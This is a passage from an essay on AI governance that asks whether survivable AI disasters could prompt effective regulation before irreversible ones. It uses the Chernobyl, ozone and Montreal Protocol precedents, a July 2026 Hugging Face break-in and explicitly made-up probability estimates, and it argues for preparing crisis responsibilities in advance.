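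*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) similarly finds that a disruptive technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, though most still fail. Chatham House acknowledges that crises do not reliably produce good rules. After Chernobyl, much of the public wanted to abolish nuclear power rather than build safer reactors. People also remember the crises that led to new institutions better than the ones that led to nothing, which makes the link between crises and new institutions look stronger than it is.

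This order would work for AI only if a disaster that people can learn from comes before one they cannot recover from, and if they then have time to act. Suppose survivable disasters occur at a rate of 10% a year and irreversible ones at 2% a year. These numbers are made up. The probability that a survivable disaster comes first is then 10/12, or 83%. If governments then need five years to agree on effective rules, the chance that they agree before any irreversible disaster is about 75%. It is 64% if they need 13 years, the time from Molina and Rowland's paper to the Montreal Protocol, and 82% if they need only one. The odds would be worse if the irreversible risk grew as AI became more capable.

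The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the kind of early warning this argument relies on. Within five months it had helped bring about a voluntary accord among companies, but no binding limit on AI development. The incident may have been too mild to prompt one. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) concludes that the year's incidents exposed poor coordination among the organisations responsible, and calls for preserving evidence and agreeing terms for independent access to it.

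Governments can prepare some of this before a larger crisis. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that officials built their response networks for the financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid only after each had begun. Like Mengesha, it recommends assigning responsibilities in advance. Preparation helped with ozone, because governments had already signed the Vienna framework when scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.
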